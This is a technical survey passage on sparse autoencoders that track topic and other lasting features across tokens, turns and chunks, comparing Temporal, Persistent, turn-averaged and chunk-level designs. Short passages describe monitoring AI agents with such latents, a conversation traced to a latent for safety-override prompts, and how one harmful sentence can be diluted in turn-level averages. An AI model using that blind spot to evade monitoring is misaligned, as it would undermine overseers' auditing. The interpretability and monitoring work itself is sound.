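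The new code has the same kind of prior as a standard SAE. Its penalty is a sum over tokens, so by Proposition 4.1 the remainders at different tokens are independent under the prior. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong and suggest allowing some correlation. The assumption can fail when a feature grows stronger throughout a document. A weighted average of the feature's past values cannot exceed the largest of them, so the prediction is always too low unless the learned maps rescale it. The remainders at successive tokens then all contain that feature.

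## The view that single features should be trained to persist

Temporal Feature Analysis moves lasting properties out of the sparse code. Another view is that they should stay in it, and that training should produce, for example, a latent for French that remains active throughout a French page. The code at a single token would then show that the text is French. To encourage this, Temporal SAEs add a term to the training loss, and Persistent SAEs give each latent its own memory.

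The idea is older than language models. In slow feature analysis, which Wiskott and Sejnowski described in 2002, a system learns functions whose outputs change as slowly as possible while their input changes. When an animal walks past a camera, the brightness of each pixel changes, but the animal is present throughout. Slow outputs therefore tend to track the causes of the input rather than its surface detail. A constant output would be the slowest, so the method also requires every output to vary.

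### Training on neighbouring tokens

Bhalla and colleagues divide the dictionary in advance. They call the first 20% of the latents high-level and the other 80% low-level. Their Temporal SAE reconstructs each activation twice:

$$\lVert x_t - \hat x_{\text{high}}(x_t) \rVert^2 + \lVert x_t - \hat x_{\text{all}}(x_t) \rVert^2.$$

The first reconstruction uses only the high-level latents, and the second uses the whole dictionary. This is the nested loss of a Matryoshka SAE with two levels. The high-level latents learn to reconstruct as much of the activation as they can on their own, and the low-level latents learn to reconstruct the rest.

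Nothing in this loss concerns time, so Bhalla and colleagues add a contrastive term. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level coefficients at token $t$ of text $i$, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity between two sets of coefficients. For a batch of $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens, the term is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

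plus the same expression with the two tokens' roles swapped. The fraction can be read as a probability that the code at one token assigns to its true predecessor, out of all $N$ earlier tokens in the batch. The loss is low when neighbouring tokens have similar codes and tokens from different pairs do not.

The mismatched tokens are called negative pairs. Without them, the term would reward only similarity between neighbours, and the high-level latents could score perfectly by taking the same values on every text. Negative pairs prevent this because a constant code gives each candidate a probability of $1/N$, which is no better than guessing. Slow feature analysis prevents the same problem by requiring its outputs to vary.

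SAE coefficients are never negative, so the similarity between two codes lies between 0 and 1. Bhalla and colleagues use this to derive a linear approximation of the loss, which falls as neighbouring tokens become more alike and rises with the average similarity across the batch. A latent equally active in every text would not lower the loss, because it would make unrelated tokens more alike as well as neighbours. In a mostly English corpus, a latent for French makes neighbouring tokens of a French text more alike and affects few other pairs. The loss therefore favours properties that last within a text and differ between texts, which is close to the definition of a document-level feature. It would also favour a latent for a name that recurs in a single article.

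Training shuffles pairs of tokens rather than single tokens, so the shuffling argument for standard SAEs does not apply. The loss depends on which activations are neighbours. But the encoder is still that of a standard SAE, which processes one vector at a time and carries nothing over from the previous token.

### Smoothness and probes

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using about 16,000 latents and allowing an average of 20 to be active per token. For each latent that was active at least once in a text, they measured smoothness by dividing its largest change between consecutive tokens by the change in the activation vector at that step, so lower scores mean smoother latents.

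| | Temporal SAE | Matryoshka SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, Pythia | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Variance explained, Gemma | 75% | 75% | 76% |
| Smoothness, Pythia: all latents | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Smoothness, Pythia: high / low group | 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.13 | – |
| Smoothness, Gemma: all latents | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Smoothness, Gemma: high / low group | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.12 | – |

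The contrastive term barely worsens reconstruction and hardly changes the dictionary's overall smoothness. It mainly separates smoother latents from jumpier ones. This separation may be fragile. When Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs, they found the same order on Gemma but the opposite order on Pythia, with 0.18 for the high-level group and 0.11 for the low-level group.

Because the smoothness score records only the largest jump, a latent that switches on once and stays on can have the same score as one that flickers throughout the text. Bhalla and colleagues also report the ratio of a latent's fast variation to its slow variation, which is more sensitive to flicker. The high-level latents scored 3.85, compared with 7.94 for the same group in a Matryoshka SAE. They are considerably steadier, but by this measure their fast variation is still greater than their slow variation.

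To find out what the latents represent, Bhalla and colleagues used the last 20 tokens of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They trained probes to predict the question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The Temporal SAE did clearly better than the standard SAEs at predicting the subject and the question, and about as well at predicting the part of speech.

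They then changed one part of the method at a time and repeated the tests on Pythia with probes limited to five latents. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Change to the Temporal SAE | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random token up to 24 places back | −2 | +11 | −10 |
| Make 50% of the latents high-level | +2 | +9 | −8 |
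| Make 10% of the latents high-level | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Penalise squared change, with no negative pairs | −7 | −10 | +1 |

The last row supports the argument for negative pairs. The simpler penalty acts directly on the change between neighbours, but its high-level latents were also less smooth, with a score 0.07 higher.

The first row shows a weakness of comparing only adjacent tokens. In the two-state chain, a property that lasts 10 tokens on average has a 90% chance of still being present at the next token, and one that lasts 100 has a 99% chance, so comparing neighbours barely distinguishes them. The chances that they continue without a break for 24 tokens are 8% and 79%. A more distant comparison should therefore favour longer-lasting properties, and the large gain in identifying the question is consistent with this. But the subject probe did not improve, so the extra information seems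 to concern the particular text more than its category. The negative pairs also reward information about the particular text.

The division between the two groups is incomplete. Bhalla and colleagues found that information about parts of speech was spread equally between them. The nested loss makes this likely because the high-level latents have to reconstruct the whole activation by themselves, including whatever the model represents about the current word. The contrastive term has the opposite effect, pushing that information out of the high-level group.

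### Activity that outlasts its subject

Bhalla and colleagues also joined four unrelated texts end to end: a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, the Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. They plotted the eight most active latents of a Temporal SAE on Gemma. Most of these latents switched on and off near the joins, but some remained active in later passages on other subjects. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model may retain earlier context and that the latents reveal it.

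The encoder has no memory, so if this activity reflects earlier text, the information must have been in the model's activations. However, the latents had broad labels, such as "formal language" and "technical terms and concepts", which could fit more than one of the four texts. Running each text separately would settle the matter. A latent that was active on the mathematics question only when Darwin's letter came before it would clearly reflect the earlier text. Such cases are probably not typical, since the median persistence Luo and colleagues measured for standard latents fell to about zero in text made of unrelated sentences.

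### Steering with high-level latents

Steering usually adds the same direction at every token, which resembles the natural activity of a persistent latent more than that of a latent for a single word. Bhalla and colleagues therefore expected high-level latents to steer better. They increased 30 latents one at a time, each at nine strengths, and had Llama 3.3 70B grade the resulting text on its coherence and on whether it expressed the intended concept.

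The Temporal SAE gave a better trade-off between the two grades than the paper's own Matryoshka SAE and a public one. The model still wrote a plausible case report when a latent for medical case reports was strongly increased, but a comparable Matryoshka latent made it repeat digits. The comparison with the public SAE is less even, because its latents have narrower descriptions and the text had to match the description. For example, the test paired latents for Colorado in the paper's own two SAEs with one for Ohio in the public SAE.

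Other researchers have begun to use the method. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trains a Temporal SAE on a mathematics model and keeps it fixed to track how reinforcement learning changes the model's features. But the paper selects latents by their activity on words associated with reasoning, and several of the latents it reports concern local patterns such as subscripts and the letters that name points in geometry. Its results are therefore weak evidence about lasting properties.

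### A memory for each latent

Luo and colleagues object to fixing a high-level group in advance, because researchers then decide how many latents should carry lasting information before looking at the data. Their Persistent SAE learns a separate timescale for each latent. A BatchTopK encoder first produces an activation $a_j^{(t)}$ for latent $j$ at token $t$. The latent then updates a running state:

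$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}.$$

The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from the states, not from the new activations. If $\lambda_j = 0$, the state equals the current activation and the latent behaves as in a standard SAE. If $\lambda_j$ is close to 1, the state is an average over many tokens. Training fits each $\lambda_j$ together with the encoder and decoder, using only the reconstruction error and the usual technique for reviving unused latents. The sparsity budget applies only to new activations, so carrying a state forward does not count against it.

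If a latent stops receiving new activations, its state shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ at each token. The half-life, or the number of tokens until half of the state remains, is

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \lambda}.$$

The state's half-life is about 7 tokens for $\lambda = 0.9$, 69 for 0.99 and 693 for 0.999, the upper limit that Luo and colleagues set. The state builds up at the same rate as it decays. With $\lambda = 0.999$, the state of a latent that had been constantly active for 256 tokens would have reached only 23% of its final value. The training sequences were 256 tokens long and each began with all states at zero, so training could not directly reward remembering anything further back.

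### How long the learned memories last

The learned memories are much shorter than these limits allow.

| $\lambda$ | Half-life in tokens | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.4 | Typical median, Pythia-160M |
| 0.46 | 0.9 | 95th percentile, Pythia-160M |
| 0.70 | 2 | Latent for ethnic diversity and discrimination, Pythia-160M |
| 0.92 | 8 | Latent for cosmology, Gemma-2-2B |

In Pythia-160M, about 95% of latents lose more than half of their state by the next token. The last two rows show the highest values among the examples Luo and colleagues give for each model. Other latents may have higher values, but the distribution shows that long memories are rare.

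The length of the training sequences does not explain this. When Luo and colleagues varied it from 32 to 512 tokens, the 95th percentile rose only from 0.39 to 0.50, which is still a half-life of about one token. Starting every coefficient at 0.1 also led to nearly the same distribution as starting every coefficient at 0.9.

A more likely reason is that long memories harm reconstruction more than they help it. They add little because the current activation already contains most of what has persisted. They are also slow to clear. If a text switched from French to English, a French latent with $\lambda = 0.99$ would take 69 tokens to lose half its state, and the decoder would add the French direction to the reconstruction of each of those tokens. The latent could not cancel this leftover state, because new activations can't be negative.

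Across seven Pythia models, the median coefficient rose with model size, from 0.125 at 160 million parameters to 0.338 at 12 billion. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may devote more of their capacity to long contexts, but they did not test this. The increase might also be because the SAEs had the same budget and dictionary size for every model. Larger models have longer activation vectors, which are probably harder to reconstruct from 20 new latents, so reusing old ones may help more.

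Memory did not improve reconstruction overall. The Persistent SAE explained 93% of the variance on Pythia and 73% on Gemma, compared with 94% and 73% for a BatchTopK SAE. It used slightly more new latents per token, about 22 compared with 19 or 20, and its decoder could also use hundreds of small leftover states. When Luo and colleagues limited the decoder to the 20 largest states, the Persistent SAE explained 92.1% on Pythia and 68.9% on Gemma, compared with 92.9% and 71.7% for the BatchTopK SAE under the same restriction. Carrying information forward therefore does not seem to free much of the sparsity budget.

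### What the slowest latents track

Luo and colleagues call the 1% of latents with the highest $\lambda$ (164 latents) "slow" and the half with the lowest $\lambda$ "fast". Many slow latents concern broad subjects, such as weather and climate or population studies of cancer. Fast latents respond to particular strings, such as "U.S. Pat. No." or the start of a database command. Slower latents are also active more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions, and faster ones on nouns. Punctuation has little content, so an encoder with limited capacity may have more room there to represent the context.

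The states of slow latents are very smooth, with scores of 0.05 on Pythia and 0.03 on Gemma, partly because the update rule multiplies every new activation by $1-\lambda$. The new activations are less smooth than those of standard SAEs, scoring 0.21 and 0.26, compared with 0.14 to 0.15 for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The training therefore produced latents that fire in bursts rather than steadily, and the averaging fills the gaps between bursts.

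To test whether the states track a text's subject, Luo and colleagues joined segments of MMLU questions from different subjects and trained a probe to identify the current subject at each token. They scored it by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they applied the same running average afterwards to the latents of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The table shows results on Gemma for probes given access to different shares of the dictionary.

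| Code and order of selection | 0.5% of latents | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, random order | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK averaged with $\lambda = 0.9$, random order | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK averaged with learned $\lambda$, slowest first | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE, random order | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

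The last row shows the method's main success. A probe that uses about 82 latents, chosen without subject labels, is nearly as accurate as one that uses all 16,384. Learning the timescales afterwards did not have this effect, so the encoder has to learn its latents and their timescales together.

However, the second row shows that a simple average over an ordinary SAE's latents gave the best probe of all when the probe could use the whole dictionary. Luo and colleagues point out that these averages give poor reconstructions, which explain 25% of the variance, or 33% with a new decoder. But someone who wanted only to track the subject could reconstruct from the original latents and use the averages just for the probe. The Persistent SAE's advantage is that it concentrates the information in a few latents that a person could inspect.

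A subject may not correspond to one latent. Luo and colleagues identified groups of latents that tend to be active within 16 tokens of each other, including groups for sports, clinical studies and family. They then compared new documents that continued the previous document's subject with new documents that changed it. The other members of a latent's group distinguished the two cases more strongly than the latent itself did, for up to 256 tokens. This suggests that a subject is spread across several latents, each active some of the time. If so, training each latent to persist may be the wrong goal, although it could still suit a property like French that has its own direction.

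### A fixed group or a learned timescale

Bhalla et al. and Luo et al. agree that a sparse code should show lasting properties, but they disagree about whether researchers should specify where in the code these properties go or let reconstruction determine it.

Luo and colleagues have good evidence that timescales form a continuous range. In visual maps of the states, subjects were clearest with the slowest 1% of latents and blurred gradually as they added faster ones, with no natural boundary at 20% or elsewhere. A few latents benefit from a memory that would harm most others. When the whole dictionary shared a single coefficient, it settled at about 0.04, which is almost no memory. With 100 shared coefficients the 95th percentile was 0.18, and with one per latent it was 0.44.

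They also checked the coefficients against the model. They sorted latents into five groups by $\lambda$ and calculated the same persistence ratio as for standard SAEs. This is a fair test because the ratio depends on the model's activations and not on the SAE's states. Groups with higher $\lambda$ had slower decay at every lag, but the two groups of a Temporal SAE did not clearly differ.

But $\lambda$ can be used only to rank the latents, not to measure how long their properties last. With a half-life of one token, almost nothing would remain after 50 tokens, yet the signal along a typical latent of a standard SAE was still above its usual level after 512. $\lambda$ measures how much the old state improves reconstruction when the encoder can also detect the property again. A feature that the model represented perfectly at every token would need no memory, so its $\lambda$ could be low even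 if the feature lasted for a whole document.

The best argument for the contrastive loss is that reconstruction encourages persistence only weakly, so anyone who wants latents that stay active may have to train for them directly. In most of the tests, the high-level latents of a Temporal SAE change more smoothly, and this smoothness comes from how the encoder responds to each vector, not from averaging. The risk is that the loss favours steady directions even where the model's own features are intermittent. For example, if the model switches off its French feature at personal names, a latent that matches that feature would score worse than one that mixes several features and stays on.

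### Memory in the model or in the dictionary

A latent's state in a Persistent SAE can stay high after the model has stopped representing the property. Suppose that a latent with $\lambda = 0.99$ has been strongly active for a long passage and then receives no new activations. After 69 tokens its state is still at half strength. A probe could read the property from that state because the dictionary's memory retains it, even if nothing in the model's activations has pointed in that direction since the passage ended.

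On average, training discourages a state from persisting after it stops matching the model's activations, because the mismatch adds to the reconstruction error. The agreement between $\lambda$ and persistence in the model suggests that this pressure works. But low average error over a corpus does not guarantee that the state is correct at a particular token.

One comparison shows how much the averaging can contribute. Luo and colleagues joined four sentences on different subjects and measured the similarity between tokens, after subtracting the sequence's average code. For the slow latents' new activations, the similarity was 0.17 within a subject and 0.14 across subjects, a gap of 0.03. For their states, the gap was 0.57. The states' information about the subject must have come from the model's activations, their only input, but the selected latents showed little of it at any one token.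 Part of the 0.57 gap arises automatically, because nearby tokens share most of the history that goes into their states, and each subject lasted only one sentence.

The dictionary's memory is a less plausible explanation for activity that persists over hundreds of tokens. In a case study on monitoring AI agents, a probe on the slow latents could still detect a malicious instruction hundreds of tokens after it ended. With $\lambda = 0.92$, less than a trillionth of a state would remain after 350 tokens, and even with $\lambda = 0.99$ only 3% would. Unless the probe depended on a few latents with exceptionally long memories, the slow latents must have become active again. Luo and colleagues likewise attribute the lasting signal to both the decaying state and renewed activation.

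A direct test would be to set all the states to zero late in a passage. If the model still represents the subject, new activations should rebuild the states within a few half-lives. If the states stay low, the earlier signal was only a record of past activations. The model might still be able to use the recorded information, because attention can retrieve it from earlier tokens even when the current activation does not contain it. But attention does not follow a fixed rate of decay, so the strength of a state would be a poor guide to how available that information is.

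## The view that a passage should get one code

Temporal SAEs and Persistent SAEs still produce a code at every token, so a 500-token French page yields 500 separate records of its language. Other researchers average the activation vectors of each passage's tokens and train an SAE on the averages, so each passage gets a single code.

### Averaging as a filter

Suppose each activation in a French text is the sum of two perpendicular components. One represents French and has a constant strength of 1. The other depends on the current word, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 3. Averaging the activations over $n$ tokens leaves the French component at 1 and, if the word component is independent from token to token, reduces that component's standard deviation to $3/\sqrt{n}$.

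| Tokens averaged | French component | Standard deviation of word component | French share of expected squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| 25 | 1 | 0.6 | 74% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.3 | 92% |
| 400 | 1 | 0.15 | 98% |

Averaging therefore keeps slow variation and filters out fast variation. If the word component had a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, averaging 100 tokens would shrink it only as much as averaging about 6 independent tokens, and the French share would be 39% instead of 92%. Whether a component counts as fast depends on the length of the passage. The topic of one paragraph survives an average over that paragraph but shrinks in an average over a chapter.

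Feature strengths are usually taken to be zero or positive, so they don't cancel when averaged over a passage. A feature active at strength 1 on 90% of tokens has an average strength of 0.9, regardless of which tokens those are, and a feature active at strength 1 on one token in 100 has an average strength of 0.01. Every feature that was active anywhere in the passage has a nonzero strength in the average, so the average can have far more active features than any single token.

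Most of those traces are negligible. Suppose a 100-token passage has 8 lasting features and each token adds 12 that occur nowhere else, all at strength 1. The average contains 1,208 features, but if their directions are perpendicular, the 8 lasting ones account for about 98.5% of its squared length. An SAE that can activate only a few latents at once can reconstruct this average well only by using them for the lasting features.

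### SAEs trained on conversation turns

*Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) applied this idea to conversations with AI assistants. Researchers at Anthropic look through transcripts for latents connected with worrying behaviour. An ordinary SAE returns thousands of activations even for a short transcript, and many of them concern syntax or exact wording.

A turn is one message from the user or the assistant. If a turn has $n$ tokens, the SAE receives the average

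$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t$$

and learns to reconstruct it. In the main comparison, Der and colleagues used layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, and only the assistant's turns, which had about 170 tokens on average. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, with about 128 active per code. An ordinary SAE with this budget gives nearly 22,000 activations for a 170-token turn, while the turn-averaged SAE gives about 128.

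They also trained a nested SAE, similar to a Matryoshka SAE. Half of its latents must reconstruct the turn's average by themselves, and the full dictionary must reconstruct each token. The table shows each design's normalised error on both tasks.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

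The turn-averaged SAE does not work on single tokens. Its error of 1.799 is higher than the error from using the same average vector for every token. Its encoder was trained on vectors in which word-specific components were small. At a single token those components are at full strength, and they probably activate latents that normally represent something else.

The per-token SAE may capture lasting properties despite its error of 0.355. The squared error of its average reconstruction over a turn cannot exceed its average squared error at single tokens, but that average reconstruction would use every latent active anywhere in the turn. The difficulty is describing the average with only 128 latents from a dictionary built for single tokens.

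The nested SAE's error is about 3% higher than the per-token SAE's on tokens and 20% higher than the turn-averaged SAE's on turn averages. One dictionary can therefore represent both scales with a modest increase in error, at least for this model and layer.

### How well the latents describe a turn

In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The per-token SAE's most active latents were for digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's most active latent was for incorrect answers to number puzzles. Being wrong is a property of the whole answer, so a turn-averaged SAE should find this kind of latent. The nested SAE also had a latent for wrong answers to puzzles.

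To compare the designs more systematically, Der and colleagues took 2,000 turns not used in training. A Claude model summarised each turn in 24 fields, including its topic, tone and text type. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared two lists of latent descriptions with the summary and chose the more complete one. For the per-token SAE, one list contained the latents with the highest activation at any token, and another contained those with the highest total activation over the turn.

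The turn-averaged list won 79.7% of its comparisons with the list based on the highest activation, but it was worse for identifying a turn. The judge matched a list to the right text out of ten 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95.0% of the time with the per-token list. A latent for a rare phrase reveals little about a whole answer, but it can easily distinguish that answer from nine others.

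The completeness test favours turn-averaged latents by design. All 24 fields describe the turn as a whole, and Claude was told not to quote or paraphrase the text, so a latent for a particular phrase could hardly match such a summary. The win rate against the same per-token list also varied from 51% to 84% across two judge models and two prompt formats, although the researchers considered the setup that produced 51% unreliable.

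The difference was smaller on a measure that didn't use a judge. This measure used a model that turns text into vectors to compare each summary field with the three most similar latent descriptions. The average similarity was 0.663 for turn-averaged latents and 0.617 to 0.647 for per-token ones. The nested SAE scored up to 0.658, although the judge had ranked its lists near the bottom, so its latents may describe turns better than the judge's choices suggest.

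The method also worked on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times longer than the average turn in training. On a 30,000-token paper about drawing grass in computer graphics, the turn-averaged SAE had active latents for computer graphics and academic writing. None of the per-token SAE's leading latents were for computer graphics. This comparison covers only two documents, which the researchers selected from about 50.

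### Tracing influence between turns

In an attribution graph, each node is an active latent, and each edge estimates how much a latent in an earlier layer contributes to one in a later layer. Graphs with one node per active latent per token soon become unmanageable. For a 10-turn conversation totalling 250 tokens, a graph over four layers would have about 128,000 nodes with a per-token SAE and about 5,000 with a turn-averaged SAE.

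For a latent $A$ in one turn and a latent $B$ in another, Der and colleagues calculated the edge as

$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{t} \alpha_{A,t}\,\big(\hat d_A \cdot g_t\big).$$

Here $n_A$ is the number of tokens in the first turn, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the activation of $A$ at token $t$, and $\hat d_A$ is its direction. The gradient $g_t$ estimates how a small change to the model's activation at token $t$ would affect $B$'s average input. For a turn-averaged SAE, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the same at every token.

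In one test, a Claude model wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of separate instructions, followed by eight questions that each called for a particular paragraph. Whichever SAE the graph used, the relevant paragraph's share of the total attribution was always higher than with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. The increases hardly differed between SAEs, so the turn-averaged SAE was no better than the others at finding the right paragraph. Even the per-token SAE's graph had only one node per latent per turn in each layer, so the test compared kinds of latents, not graph sizes.

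The turn-averaged SAE did less well on two further tests. In the first, the researchers added the direction of $A$ to every token in its turn and measured the actual change in $B$. The edges predicted the sign of the change almost perfectly for all three SAEs, but they predicted its size less well for the turn-averaged SAE. The second test measured how much of the model's computation passed through each SAE's latents instead of through unexplained error, and the turn-averaged SAE had the lowest scores and the nested SAE the highest.

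In one 14-turn conversation, the model first refused a request, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The turn-averaged graph traced the nonsense to a latent for prompts that try to override safety rules, while the per-token graph traced it to latents for chemical names and JSON, a data format. This is only one example, and the researchers built the simplified graph by hand.

### Predicting the neighbouring passage

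Conversations can be divided into turns, but other texts need different boundaries. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each step in a model's written reasoning its own code. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides ordinary text into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens.

They trained their SAEs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using a billion tokens from the Pile. Each training example was a pair of adjacent chunks from the same document. The model read the two chunks separately, so neither could receive information from the other through attention. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the chunks' average activations and $\hat y$ is the SAE's output, two of the designs minimise

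$$\text{Mean-Chunk:}\quad \lVert \hat y(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert^2,$$

$$\text{Cross-Chunk:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\lVert \hat y(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat y(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert^2\big].$$

Mean-Chunk reconstructs the chunk it receives, much like a turn-averaged SAE. Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbouring chunk instead. Joint-Chunk does both, using the whole dictionary to reconstruct the chunk and half of the dictionary to predict its neighbour.

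The change of target matters because averaging does not remove all the detail specific to a chunk. The two chunk means are $\mu_A = u + v_A$ and $\mu_B = u + v_B$, where $u$ is what the chunks share, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ are unrelated and average to zero. In the French example with 100-token chunks, $u$ has a squared length of 1, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ each have an expected squared length of 0.09. A Mean-Chunk SAE that outputs only $u$ has an error of 0.09, which it can reduce by encoding $v_A$ too. For Cross-Chunk, outputting $u$ also gives an error of 0.09, but adding $v_A$ doubles the error to 0.18.

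Cross-Chunk training discourages latents for details that do not help predict the next passage. The remaining latents represent the subject and anything else that neighbouring passages tend to share, such as their language, file format or a recurring name. These are mostly document-level features. Temporal SAEs have a similar aim, but their contrastive loss compares the codes of adjacent tokens with each other, and the SAE must still reconstruct every token.

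Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense network to predict one chunk's average from the other's, as a benchmark for Cross-Chunk. It explained 68% of the variance, which is good evidence of persistence in the model's activations. Lubana and colleagues reported a figure of up to 80%, but they fitted their weights to the same activation the weights were meant to match, a weakness Wang and colleagues' test avoids. The two figures are not comparable, because averaging over each chunk removes much of the fast variation that would be hardest to predict.

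The sparse codes retained most of this predictable information. A Joint-Chunk SAE explained 67% of the variance in the neighbour's average and 93% of the variance in the chunk's own average.

### What chunk-level latents represent

To find out how many latents stand for general concepts, Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary. They gave a language model ten strongly activating passages for each latent, all from different documents. A latent passed if at least six of the passages shared a concept and no rule about wording or formatting was enough to explain the pattern.

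For Mean-Chunk, 34.8% of the latents passed, compared with 17.2% for a BatchTopK SAE and 16.8% for a Temporal SAE. With samples of 1,000, chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large. But about two-thirds of the Mean-Chunk latents failed, so averaging alone does not guarantee that a latent represents a general concept.

The same study looked for latents that track kinds of reasoning, such as backtracking, in which a writer abandons a plan and tries another. A language model rewrote backtracking passages to remove words like "wait" but keep the change of plan. The chosen Mean-Chunk latent still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the chosen latents from the two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. The rewriting removed words that had activated those token-level latents, which made the test harder for them. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE had the highest average detection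 rate across the five kinds of reasoning.

The paper measures lasting activity with a quantity called persistence lift. For each latent, this is the probability that it is active in both of two adjacent chunks from one document, minus the probability that it is active in both of two chunks from different documents:

$$\text{lift} = P(\text{active in both} \mid \text{same document}) - P(\text{active in both} \mid \text{shuffled}).$$

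The shuffled pairs have the same lengths as the real ones. An SAE's score is the average over its latents, and Cross-Chunk had the highest score.

This ranking is less informative than it looks, because lift gives much more weight to common latents than to rare ones. Subtracting the shuffled value removes coincidences but doesn't correct this. If a latent is active in a share $p$ of all chunks and the correlation between neighbouring chunks is $\rho$, its lift is $\rho\,p(1-p)$. A French latent that is active in every chunk of 1% of documents, and nowhere else, has a perfect correlation but a lift of only 0.0099. A latent that is active in 30% of chunks, with a correlation of 0.3, has a lift of 0.063.

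Activation rates also mean different things for different designs. Wang and colleagues average a token-level SAE's codes over a chunk, so one active token makes a latent count as active, while a chunk-level latent must be active in the chunk's single code. Dividing each lift by $p(1-p)$ would make the comparison fairer.

A retrieval test gives clearer evidence that Cross-Chunk codes carry information about a document. The task was to match a chunk to another from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. At most 10% of the distinct words in the two chunks appeared in both, so matching words would help little. The right chunk's code was among the five most similar 77.0% of the time for Cross-Chunk and 64.1% for a Temporal SAE, the best token-level design. Guessing would succeed 0.7% of the time.

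Cross-Chunk had an advantage on this test because it was trained to relate chunks from the same document. The test used new documents, so the SAE had learned something general about what passages share. A match might still depend on a rare name that occurs in both passages, because the limit on shared words does not exclude this.

### What a single code leaves out

A single code does not record where in a passage a property begins or ends. Suppose the first half of a page is in French and the second half is in English. The French component has half its usual strength in the page's average, as it would if the page changed language at every sentence. Finding the switch requires dividing the page into smaller chunks, which have noisier averages.

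Some of the lost positions are recoverable from the encoder. Before applying a threshold, it computes a linear function of the average, which is the same as averaging that function over the tokens:

$$w \cdot \bar{x} + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(w \cdot x_t + b\big).$$

Each token therefore makes a definite contribution to the latent's activity, but that contribution includes all the word-specific variation that the average removed. If the French component is 1 and this variation has a standard deviation of 3 along the latent's encoding direction, a single token is weak evidence of whether the text is French at that point. Averaging over a few dozen neighbouring tokens would show roughly where the language changes.

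Brief content is harder to recover. A 10-token instruction in a 1,000-token turn contributes only 1% of the average, however important it is to what the model does next, so its latents may not be among the 128 that stay active. This matters for the auditing work that motivated turn-averaged SAEs, because a transcript can be harmless except for one sentence.

The model also never computes with these averages directly. Each feed-forward block receives the vector for one token, and at the start of a turn, the average includes later tokens that the model has not yet processed. The nearest equivalent is an attention head that spreads its attention evenly over a finished turn. Such a head would receive $W_V \bar{x}$, by the attention formula given earlier. The broad first-layer heads that Gibson studied do something similar with recent text, but heads that attend to particular words do not.

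A direction learned from averages can still affect the model. When Wang and colleagues added latent directions to the activations at every token, Mean-Chunk latents steered the output towards their described concepts more effectively than latents from the other designs. They tested each latent at several strengths and kept its best score, so the results show what steering can achieve under favourable conditions but don't establish that the model normally uses these directions in the same way.

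### Pooling the latents of an ordinary SAE

A simpler way to get one code for a passage is to run an ordinary SAE on every token and combine the results. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, keep each latent's highest activation across a document. They use the resulting codes to compare datasets, group documents and search for texts with a given property.

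These codes can capture properties of a whole text. Jiang and colleagues compared film descriptions from different genres and, separately, answers written in different tones. They looked for the latents whose frequency differed most. GPT-5 then rated how well the top five matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same property and 0.5 for a related one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones.

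Pooling by the highest activation preserves a latent that is active at only a few scattered tokens, but it also preserves mistakes. The latent described earlier, which is active on 20% of French tokens and 0.1% of English ones, would be active at least once in about 39% of 500-token English texts. Its average activity would separate the languages much better, because it is active 200 times as often in French. The highest activation would be better for detecting a single unusual request in a long transcript.

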